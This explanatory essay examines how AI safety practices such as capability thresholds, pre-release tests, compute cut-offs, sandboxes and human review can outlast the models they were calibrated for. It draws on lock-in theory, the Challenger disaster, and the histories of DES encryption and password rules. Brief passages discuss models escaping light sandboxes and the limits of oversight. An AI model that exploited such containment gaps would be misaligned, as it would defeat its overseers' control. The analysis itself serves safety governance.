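# How safety practices calibrated on weak models become entrenched norms for stronger ones

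## What does it mean for a safety practice to outlast the models it was set for?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers test them for a few severe dangers, chiefly help with making biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Many large developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that describes these tests and the precautions that follow from the results. Companies have their own names for it, such as Responsible Scaling Policy or Preparedness Framework. The idea came from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, and the developer Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

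Under most frameworks, testers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer has promised stronger protection. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. A model that crosses a threshold needs more safeguards, such as filters on its answers, restrictions on who may use it, or better security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for holding back a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve provided for their own revision, so if an outdated rule survives in one of them, it is not because there is no procedure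 for changing it.

Other habits concern containment, the limits on what a model can reach while its developer trains, tests or deploys it. Developers usually contain a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where it can run programs without touching real systems.

Developers and governments began to establish these practices for the models of 2023, which Anthropic (2026) described as "essentially chat interfaces" when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. A person typed, the model replied with text, and the person took any action that followed. By the time of the rewrite, models could browse the web, run code, operate a computer and carry out long chains of actions unaided.

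METR measures the change by a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia counts as a one-minute task, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation counts as a nine-minute one. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons the following January and put the GPT-4 of March 2023 at 3.5 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes, about ninety times as long.

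### What each practice takes for granted

A safety practice works only while a certain fact about the models, called its validity condition, remains true. Five practices from the early period have quite different validity conditions.

| Practice | Validity condition |
|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Models fail the test even when testers bring out their full ability |
| Fixed capability thresholds | Evaluators can tell which side of the line a model is on |
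| Compute cut-offs, which apply a rule above a set amount of training computation | Training computation is a fair guide to dangerous ability |
| Light sandboxes | The model lacks the skill to get out |
| Human reading of outputs | People can keep up with the volume and recognise a bad output when they see one |

Tests before release can provide good evidence that a model's risk is low, but much weaker evidence that it is high. A model that cannot answer laboratory questions that a biology student could is unlikely to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Passing proves much less, because answering questions is far easier than building a weapon. Anthropic reported that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low, though the results do not establish that it is high either. The company supported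 a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

A model's failure on a test is also informative only if the testers tried hard enough to draw out its abilities, an effort known as elicitation. When METR switched to different software for running models, the measured time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the same tasks, and its scores dropped by a statistically significant amount. A developer that tests with only one set-up may therefore clear a model because of the set-up's limits rather than the model's.

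Human review of model outputs had known weaknesses even for chatbots. In one common training method, a model learns from people's ratings of its outputs. These ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Review is harder when models act on their own, because they work quickly and in complicated environments. Some developers now ask users to confirm an agent's plan before it proceeds, which helps if the user can judge the plan.

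A light sandbox is adequate only if the model can't escape it. This is the hardest of the five conditions to check from the outside, because a sandbox the model could escape looks the same as a secure one until the model tries to leave.

### Four outcomes

Some old practices still work, so age is a poor guide to whether a practice is still sound. Anthropic's 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a stated level of ability. Anthropic says this form pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, which have been in place since May 2025.

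Other practices become too weak. A clear example would be a developer continuing to clear models with a quick biology test that once ruled out danger but that most new models now pass.

A practice can also become too strict, a possibility often left out of discussions of lagging safety rules. Suppose a government sets a training compute threshold meant to cover only the few most powerful models. As developers train with more compute, ordinary models start to exceed the threshold, and their developers face duties meant for exceptional ones. At the same time, better algorithms make models more capable for the same amount of compute, so the threshold may also miss a dangerous model.

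Finally, someone may replace the practice. Anthropic restructured its framework in 2026, partly because, it argued, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for much stronger models. A change like this could correct an excessive rule or retreat from a necessary one, depending on whether the danger behind the old rule still existed. We can't determine that from the wording of the new policy.

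### What would count as entrenchment

Calling a practice entrenched is a stronger criticism than saying it has persisted. A practice is entrenched when the difficulty of changing it keeps it in use after its validity condition has failed. To show this, a critic needs evidence that the condition failed, that the people responsible could have known, and that the difficulty of changing the practice explains why they did not act sooner.

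Dates and documents can largely establish the first two points, which are when models began to pass the test or get out of the sandbox, and when a published result or an internal warning made this known. The burden of changing the practice is harder to establish. It may be money, staff time, a renegotiation with regulators, or the loss of comparability with earlier results. Delay may also have an innocent explanation. The evidence may have been ambiguous, the developer may have deliberately kept an over-strict rule as a safety margin, or the next scheduled review may not have been due. Burden is a more likely explanation if an organisation promptly fixes rules that are easy to change but leaves equally outdated ones that are hard to change, or if it changes a rule soon after the change becomes easier to make.

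METR's own task suite is a good test case because METR documented its decline in public. The suite had 170 tasks in March 2025. By January 2026 METR had expanded it to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that was still too few, and only five of them had human timings. In March METR (2026) warned that results were growing more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and correcting one modelling mistake cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The same month Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She called the benchmark "nearly saturated", meaning that models did so well on it that it barely distinguished between them. From May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried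 a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A suite with much longer tasks followed in November.

So the condition had failed for the best models by spring, and METR knew. The work required is a plausible reason for the wait, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. But this was at most a very mild form of entrenchment, because METR stopped vouching for the top of its scale and did not keep extending the old chart. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the chart ended with a model added in May. The wait left a gap of about six months in the public record.

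Anthropic's quick biology tests are a similar case. The company recognised that the tests no longer showed that risk was low. Better evidence was slow to arrive, so in the meantime the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and its decisions no longer depended on the outdated tests.

### How far models move between reviews

Fixed review dates delay changes to a safety practice even when everyone is willing to make them. If a condition the practice depends on fails at a random time, the wait until the next review averages half the interval, or about six months with yearly reviews.

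How much models can change in that time depends on how quickly their capabilities grow. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later calculated doubling times of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. In November 2026, METR's update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

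| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (reported March 2025) | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.3× |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 1.6× | 2.6× | 6.9× |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 2.0× | 4.1× | 17× |
| 3.6 months (reported November 2026) | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× |

At the pace reported in March 2025, the horizon would grow to 3.3 times its length between a developer's annual reviews of its rules. At the newer pace, that much growth takes a little over six months. A developer that kept its annual review would not have relaxed anything on paper, but each review would now have to account for a tenfold change.

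The formula also shows how long a safety margin lasts. If a test's tasks are four times as long as the best model can manage, the margin is two doublings, which took 14 months at the old rate and take about seven at the new one. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) says it mostly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage in one to two years. At a 3.6-month doubling time, those tasks must be between ten and a hundred times as long as the current horizon. Tasks of that length are also the most expensive to time people on.

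The growth factors depend on the doubling time, which is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put yearly growth between 8 and 13 times. The choice of period affects growth more, as the table shows.

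*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious doubt. Using OpenAI's and Google's own data on real research work, Naam finds that their internal time horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. Those estimates rely on a conversion through a separate capability index, which may account for part of the gap. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that holds up, a tenfold yearly change describes well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and ability on messier work is growing more slowly.

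A time horizon is a poor measure of risk. It is based mainly on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use. It does not measure how much a model could help with a biological weapon. Its 50% success rate also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger, because an attacker who can easily retry may need a much lower rate, while one who gets a single chance will want a higher one.

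The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete can reflect different gains in ability, even within software. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so the first roughly eightfold increase since 2023 overstates how much models improved.

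Risk also depends on things outside the model, including who can use it, what it can access and which safeguards surround it. Two copies of a model have the same time horizon even if one runs in a sandbox behind filters and the other has open internet access and a user's passwords. The validity conditions also fail at different time horizons. A biology test may stop ruling out danger after one doubling of the horizon, while a well-built sandbox may still work after several more.

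## Why do organisations keep rules after the reasons for them have changed?

A rule can stay out of date for months while it waits for an annual review, but some stay out of date for decades. A common explanation is that rules get harder to change the longer people use them. Economists and sociologists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly through the history of typewriters, railways and manufacturing firms, and they still disagree about how often it happens.

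### Lock-in through increasing returns

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its layout to a fault in an early machine. The typebars jammed if a typist struck keys in quick succession, and because the print appeared underneath the carriage, the typist might type a whole row of one letter before noticing. Christopher Sholes, who was improving the machine, rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. By the 1890s other makers sold machines that showed the print or had no typebars, so the reason for the layout had mostly gone. Yet the American industry settled on QWERTY in those same years.

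David's explanation centres on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the QWERTY layout from the start. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could hire people trained on its layout, and the training was more useful to a typist if many offices had matching machines. Each office or typist that adopted QWERTY therefore made it more attractive to the next. Retraining was expensive for typists, but manufacturers could refit their machines cheaply, so they adopted the layout typists already knew. QWERTY's initial lead was tiny, with little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

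Economists call this path dependence, a process in which early choices narrow later ones even when better options appear. They call the end state lock-in. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind a much-cited 1989 article, models this process. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half B. Each adopter makes one permanent choice, and the payoff from a technology rises with the number of people who have already chosen it.

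Someone who prefers technology A gets a payoff of *a* + *r* × (earlier adopters of A) from choosing A and *b* + *r* × (earlier adopters of B) from choosing B, where *a* is larger than *b*. That person will still choose B once its lead exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. If the preference is worth 3 points and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, the lead has to pass 30. Until one technology has a large enough lead, the gap between them rises and falls at random. After that, people who prefer A and people who prefer B both choose the leader, and its lead only grows. Which technology wins depends on who happened to arrive first, and the winner may be the worse one. Where popularity lowers the payoff, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good dam sites, adopters move back to whichever technology is behind, and the two share the market.

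Arthur thought a different case was the most common in practice, and it is much closer to an outdated safety rule. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. The conditions change, but by then users and supporting equipment have adapted to it, and better alternatives cannot get started. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. This kind of lock-in doesn't require an accident at the start, so a rule can be locked in now even if it was sensible when it was written. Railways also show how the cost of changing can depend on what others do. The economic history entry *Path Dependence* explains that a line changing gauge before its neighbours has to pay for the conversion and also loses the savings from running trains across their track.

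### A test suite with forty users

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose forty organisations use an old test suite, and each values it at 5 points, plus 0.1 for every other user whose results it can compare with its own. A better suite then comes out, worth 8 points plus the same 0.1 per other user. Each organisation gets 5 + 39 × 0.1 = 8.9 from the old suite. One that switches alone gets only 8, because it has nobody to compare results with. If all forty switched, each would get 11.9.

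| Organisations that have already moved | Payoff to the next one if it stays | Payoff if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 39 | 5.0 | 11.9 |

No organisation gains by moving first, so they all stay where they are. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and the online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes staying with an old technology as one, stable even though everyone could be better off with a different technology. Five organisations moving together would be enough to make the other thirty-five follow, one at a time, though each of the five would lose half a point at first.

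The old suite stays in use because so many people already use it. With 30 users instead of 40, each would get only 7.9 from staying, and any of them would do better to leave, even if no one else did. The quality gap between the two suites is the same in both cases.

An outsider could also pay organisations to move. The first would need just over 0.9 points, the next 0.7, then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, after which the rest would move without payment. The payments would total about 2.5 points, against a combined gain of 120. Arthur was more pessimistic about subsidies, because adopters in his model can never change their minds and each new one widens the gap. A small, late subsidy has no effect in that model, so he thought a government with a clear favourite should act at the outset.

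Fast progress in AI can loosen this kind of lock-in as well as cause it. As models saturate the old suite, its basic value falls. Once that value drops from 5 to 4, staying is worth only 7.9, and the first organisation leaves without being paid to. This happens only if users notice the drop, and poor elicitation can hide it.

### Habits inside one organisation

Managers at an AI developer can order a change, which nobody could do in the typewriter market. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, accept that this makes total lock-in unlikely within a single organisation. Instead, they describe a range of options that narrows over three phases. In the first, choices are fairly open. In the second, one choice starts to reinforce itself. In the third, people keep repeating that choice, with small variations, even when a better one is available.

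A developer might choose one biology test over another for its first safety framework simply because a contractor has it ready. Staff then learn to run the test, managers set aside two days for it in the release schedule, the board gets used to a chart of its scores, and outside experts use it to compare releases. Each of these changes makes the test easier to use again or its results more informative. After a few years, replacing it would mean changing the schedule, the chart and the training together, and a new employee who doubts the test still runs it.

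Sydow and colleagues name four forces that can drive the middle phase: people who follow the same rule can anticipate one another, practices come to fit together, repetition builds skill, and people adopt what they expect others to adopt. The pattern helps for a while, and that early success is part of the definition. Later, circumstances change and the pattern starts to do harm, which they call a rationality shift. For a safety practice, this shift happens when its validity condition fails.

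Path dependence also differs from escalating commitment because it begins with success. In escalating commitment, managers stick with a course that failed from the beginning because they fear losing face. An example is a test that never measured danger but that managers defend to avoid embarrassment. Money already spent is also a weak explanation for keeping old rules, since every organisation has made past investments and most organisations still change course. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020), a later reply to critics, calls true path dependence "more the exception than the rule".

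An organisation can also get stuck on its own, by becoming good at an inferior procedure. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call this a competency trap. Good results with the inferior procedure lead people to practise it more, so they never get enough experience with a better one to make it worth using. Levitt and March draw on studies of aircraft factories, where the labour cost of each airframe fell as more were built. The cost of the *n*th was roughly the cost of the first multiplied by *n*^(−*a*), where *a* is a constant.

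Suppose each doubling of experience cuts the cost of running a test by a fifth. A team whose first run of the old test cost 100 pays about 26 by the sixty-fourth. A new test costs 50 on its first run, which is half what the old test cost at first but nearly twice what the team pays now. The new test would become cheaper on its eighth run, but only if the team kept using it that long. Levitt and March expect organisations to escape this trap when the new procedure is much better than the old one. They add that trying several alternatives and settling on one quickly makes the trap more likely, while learning a new procedure quickly makes it less likely.

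Levitt and March's account of superstitious learning may matter even more for safety. People learn superstitiously when they credit a routine with results it did not cause, an easy mistake when nearly any routine would have led to the same result. Disasters are rare, so a release usually passes without one whether the safety test was good or poor. If each release carried a 1% chance of disaster, a developer would still have about an 82% chance of getting through twenty releases without one. Staff could reasonably feel that the test worked, though the record would contain very little evidence either way. They may also have forgotten why the test exists, because routines, according to Levitt and March, pass on the lessons of experience without the experience itself.

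In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a more general explanation, structural inertia. Customers, investors and regulators favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. That requires stable routines, which are slow to change. By their definition, an organisation is inert if it reorganises much more slowly than its environment changes. A developer that rewrites its safety framework every year is quick by the standards of most industries, but it would count as inert if its models' time horizon grew tenfold between rewrites.

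Sydow and colleagues point out that structural inertia affects every organisation and tends to grow with age and size, whereas path dependence arises only where a practice reinforces itself. If general inertia is the problem, a growing developer should become slower at revising all its rules, but path dependence should preserve only the few rules that the developer has built a lot around.

### Rules borrowed from other organisations

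Organisations also copy each other's rules. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 article) describes three ways in which organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments or from other organisations they depend on, such as large customers. Mimetic copying happens when nobody knows what works and a respected competitor's method looks like a safe choice. Normative pressure comes from the professions, as people with similar training move between employers and take their ideas of good practice with them.

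Uncertainty encourages organisations to imitate each other, and AI safety has plenty of it. Organisations can copy a revised rule as easily as the original, but they may keep an outdated one if they copied it without the reasoning behind it. A developer that copies a threshold this way doesn't know which conditions it depends on, so it can't check whether they still hold, and may keep the threshold long after the company that devised it has dropped it. Similar wording in two companies' frameworks is weak evidence of such copying, because companies with the same problem can reach the same answer independently. It would be stronger evidence if one company's framework contained an odd detail that made sense only at the other.

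### When the rule stays and practice drifts

In the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, practice changed but the written standard did not, whereas in the earlier examples practice stayed the same while its surroundings changed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it.

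Under the design, gas was not supposed to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, investigated and decided that they understood the cause. They calculated that a ring would still seal with more damage than they had seen, and they accepted the risk. Engineers found deeper erosion after later flights, and in January 1985, after the coldest launch until then, they found soot that had blown past a primary ring.

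The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found a repeated sequence. Engineers saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each accepted departure became the baseline for judging the next, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. She found that managers came to see a fault as normal by following NASA's procedures for handling risk, not by knowingly breaking the rules.

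In July 1985 NASA placed a launch constraint on the joint, which required the problem to be dealt with before the shuttle flew. The constraint formally remained in place to the end, but the manager responsible for the boosters waived it for every later flight, including the last. The night before that launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather, but Thiokol's managers reversed the advice after NASA officials challenged it.

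Normalized deviance differs from path dependence in both the evidence it leaves and the remedy it needs. An investigator can find an outdated rule by checking its revision history, which will show that nobody has changed the text. With normalized deviance, the text looks sound, so the investigator has to look for waivers, exceptions, and explanations of why a warning did not count this time. An outdated rule needs revising, whereas NASA needed to enforce the standard it had. An outdated rule can also lead to normalized deviance. If nobody can get the rule changed, staff have good reason to start granting exceptions, and they may keep granting them in cases where the rule is right.

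### Were the famous lock-ins real?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued since 1990 that many supposed lock-ins were efficient or did not last. They began with the keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments in which a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in 1932, saved enough time to repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found the Navy's methods poor and reported signs that Dvorak had been involved. They preferred a 1956 government study, in which retrained typists did no better than typists given more practice on QWERTY. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further, finding that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time and place. That weakens the claim that the layout was an accident, but it does not rule out Arthur's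 more common case, in which a good solution stays in use after the problem it solved has gone.

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis separated three kinds of path dependence. In the first, history determines the outcome but nothing is lost, as with which side of the road a country drives on. In the second, people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. Only in the third did they know, or could they have known, of a better option that was worth switching to, and Liebowitz and Margolis considered this kind rare. A claim that a rule has become entrenched has to meet a similarly demanding test.

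They also argued that inefficiency attracts people who can profit by fixing it. In the test-suite example, a company that owned the new suite and could charge for it would spend 2.5 points to win over the first five users, then recover the money from a gain of 120. Laboratory evidence points the same way. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan concluded from their experiments that the danger of markets staying with an inferior product lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". They had looked for such markets and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

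Defenders of path dependence have conceded part of this. David said in 1985 that one story could not show how much of the world works the same way. In a longer answer to his critics, he argued that the economic importance of path dependence is difficult to judge because doing so means comparing whole histories, including ones that never happened, and not only their end points. For example, nobody can observe how good Dvorak keyboards would be after a century of investment. Sydow and colleagues add that whether a practice is inefficient always depends on the standard of comparison, and that a practice may suit one department while harming the organisation.

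The argument from profit is weaker for safety rules than for keyboards. A typist who switches to a better layout types faster. Much of the benefit of a better safety test goes to people outside the company, who pay nothing for it, and the test may prevent the company from releasing a product. Many test suites are also free, so no owner would profit from moving everyone to a new one. Markets may still correct the tests that developers use to compare performance and advertise their models, but there is less reason to expect them to correct a test whose main effect is to delay a launch.

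### Other reasons an old rule might survive

Even so, many old safety rules will remain in place for reasons that have little to do with entrenchment. Four of these reasons are plausible enough to check first.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would point to entrenchment instead |
|---|---|---|
| The rule still works | New checks, with strong elicitation, find that its validity condition holds | The checks find that the condition has failed, and the rule stays |
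| Review is expensive | The organisation revises the rule soon after someone else supplies the evidence | The evidence is public and free, and the rule stays |
| Competitors deter change | The organisation follows quickly when competitors change, or when a law binds them all | Competitors have changed, and the old rule stays |
| The rule was meant to bind | Documents from its adoption say that it should be hard to change, and why | The rule was easy to change at first and became harder as other things came to depend on it |

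Competition is easy to confuse with the deadlock over the test suite, because in both cases each organisation waits for the others to move. But once all forty users have the new suite, none of them wants to go back, whereas each company could save money by quietly dropping a costly safeguard while its competitors kept theirs. A joint change that lasts without enforcement therefore suggests that the obstacle was coordination, while one that is soon abandoned suggests competition.

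An organisation may need a long, expensive laboratory trial to find out whether a rule is out of date, and until it knows, it may be right to leave the rule alone. A rule is entrenched when the organisation already knows it is out of date but finds it hard to change. An organisation that never commissions the trial can make these cases difficult to tell apart, so it matters whether it looked for cheaper evidence or ignored evidence that others offered.

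Rules that were deliberately made difficult to change are the hardest to judge. A company may make a safety commitment this way because it expects to be tempted to weaken it later, when a competitor is ahead and a release is nearly ready. Such a rule will sometimes block a sensible revision, and the company may have accepted this in advance. Difficulty in changing the rule therefore doesn't show that something is wrong, particularly if the proposed change would loosen the rule and the danger it addresses remains. But if the same procedure also blocks changes that would make the rule stricter, the aim of guarding against temptation doesn't explain the difficulty.

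## How long did outdated safety standards last in other fields?

Rules for encryption, genetic research and aircraft are decades older than rules for AI, and official notices show when regulators changed them. A fair measure of the delay is the time between the first strong public evidence that a rule's validity condition had failed and the date a changed rule took effect. Choosing the starting date takes judgement, and for several rules another reasonable choice would move it by years.

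### A 56-bit key

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977 to protect its unclassified data. Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, so an attacker who tries every possible key will eventually read the message. A DES key has 56 binary digits, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* (1977) described success by this method as "extremely unlikely in typical threat environments". The bureau, which later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), expected the protection to outlast the equipment that used it. It acknowledged that new technology might change the odds and promised to review the standard within five years.

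The Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had already objected that the key was too short. A chip that tested one key every microsecond would need about 2,300 years to try every key, but a million such chips running in parallel would need only 20 hours. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalled that his first estimate, in 1975, was a $650 million machine that took a week. He and Hellman soon lowered the estimate to $20 million and a day.

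Engineers at a National Bureau of Standards workshop in August 1976 concluded that a machine able to find a DES key in a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990 (*Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, 1976). They gave their own million-chip design, at $72 million, a 10–20% chance of success. Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits, but industry engineers answered that a longer key might delay production of the chips by a year or two. Manufacturers and likely users thought 56 bits would be enough for 10 to 15 years. Officials therefore had a rough expiry date in mind, and critics had an earlier one, but the standard included neither.

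The US government reaffirmed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) after reviews in 1983 and 1987. Banks built their payment systems around it, and the American financial industry came to depend on it almost entirely, according to NIST's history, *Data Encryption Standard*. In August 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener presented a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours on average. He used only mature technology so that nobody could dismiss the design as a guess about the future (Wiener, 1994, *Efficient DES Key Search*).

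Four months after the presentation, officials reaffirmed DES a third time. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1993) repeats the "extremely unlikely" sentence from 1977 word for word. The main change let agencies run DES in software, which made it easier to use. But NIST said it would consider stronger alternatives in 1998. In *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999), it explained that it had thought the key was long enough for the standard's expected life. Anyone who needed more security could encrypt three times with different keys, a method called Triple DES.

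Volunteers linking computers over the internet found a DES key in five months in 1997, and another in 39 days early in 1998. That July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine it had built in under a year for less than $250,000. At 88 billion keys a second, the machine could test about a quarter of the possible keys in 56 hours, and an average search would have taken nearly five days. In January 1999, a worldwide team that included EFF found a key in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

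NIST proposed a revision that same month. From 25 March 2000, federal agencies could use single DES only in existing systems, and new systems were to use Triple DES until a permanent replacement was ready. The government approved that replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard, in November 2001 and withdrew DES on 19 May 2005. The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2005) includes comments from fifteen organisations and individuals. Three opposed the withdrawal, citing large investments in DES technology.

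Those investments look like lock-in, and Diffie predicted in 1998 that they would keep DES in use for decades, but they may not fully explain why it lasted. EFF accused the government of pressing companies to stay with weak encryption and of hiding how easily it could be broken. IBM, which designed the algorithm, had shortened the key on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to *The Data Encryption Standard*, an appendix to a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. But a Senate inquiry found in 1978 that the agency had not tampered with the design and that IBM thought the key was long enough.

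According to the same appendix, government researchers in the early 1970s expected the technology to last until the late 1990s. It roughly did, which makes the record look better. The clearest failure was therefore the 1993 review, when NIST kept a sentence that a design with a cost estimate had just contradicted.

### Replacing encryption before it fails

Governments began replacing current encryption standards much earlier. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could solve some of them. No such machine existed when NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016. NIST published the first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Under a draft timetable it released that November, federal agencies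 would stop using the vulnerable methods by 2035.

In December 2026 a different threat shortened the timetable. OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so an attacker does not need a quantum computer to exploit them. The companies told the government, which on 2 December urged organisations to move to the new standards faster. Eight large technology companies backed that advice the same day in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

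The companies could react this quickly because replacement standards were already finished. In 1998 NIST had Triple DES as a stopgap, but the permanent replacement was still three years away. Outsiders can also check less this time, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, whereas EFF published complete plans for its machine so that anyone could verify the result. Publishing the methods would have made the case for changing more convincing, but it would also have helped attackers while the old standards were still in use.

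A replacement can also become outdated. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems.

### Password rules

NIST also gave influential advice on passwords in its *Electronic Authentication Guideline* of June 2004, by William Burr and two colleagues. The guideline estimated how hard a password is to guess in bits, with each extra bit doubling the number of guesses. It gave a password 4 bits for its first character and 2 for each of the next seven, plus a bonus of 6 if the system required capital letters and non-alphabetic characters. The bonus raised an eight-character password from 18 bits to 24, which would make it 64 times as hard to guess.

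The authors adapted these figures from Claude Shannon's experiments, around 1950, on how well people predict the next letter in English text, and they acknowledged that they had little data on the passwords people really choose. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2017 that NIST's administrators had refused to show him any such data and that he had relied on a paper from the mid-1980s. He said he regretted much of the advice.

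Forced password changes date back at least to 1985, when the Defense Department's *Password Management Guideline* recommended a maximum password life of one year and based the limit on a formula. If an attacker makes *R* guesses a day, a password lasts *L* days and there are *S* equally likely passwords, the chance of a correct guess is about *L* × *R* / *S*, so halving the password's life halves the risk. Many organisations later settled on 90 days. The formula works only if every password is equally likely and each new one is unrelated to the last.

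Two studies presented in October 2010 showed that people did not behave as the password rules assumed. Matt Weir and colleagues ran guessing attacks on leaked passwords, including 32 million from the website RockYou, and found that NIST's estimates poorly predicted how long passwords withstood attack. Users met the composition rules in predictable ways, such as putting a "1" at the end. Yinqian Zhang and colleagues studied more than 7,700 accounts at a university that forced regular password changes. Given an old password, they could guess the next one within seconds for 41% of the passwords they tested.

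NIST revised the guideline in 2011 and again in 2013, and kept the estimates both times. In June 2017, NIST reversed its advice in a new edition that recommended against composition rules and routine expiry. It said organisations should instead reject commonly used and leaked passwords, and require a change if there is evidence of a breach. The 2025 edition prohibited composition rules and routine expiry for systems that follow the guideline. No single disaster or demonstration preceded the 2017 change. Researchers had built up the evidence over several years, and the guideline's new authors accepted it.

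By then, other organisations had copied the old rules into their own. Version 4.0 of the payment card industry's security standard, published in 2022, five years after NIST dropped the idea, still listed changing passwords every 90 days as one way to comply where a password was the only protection.

### Genetic research

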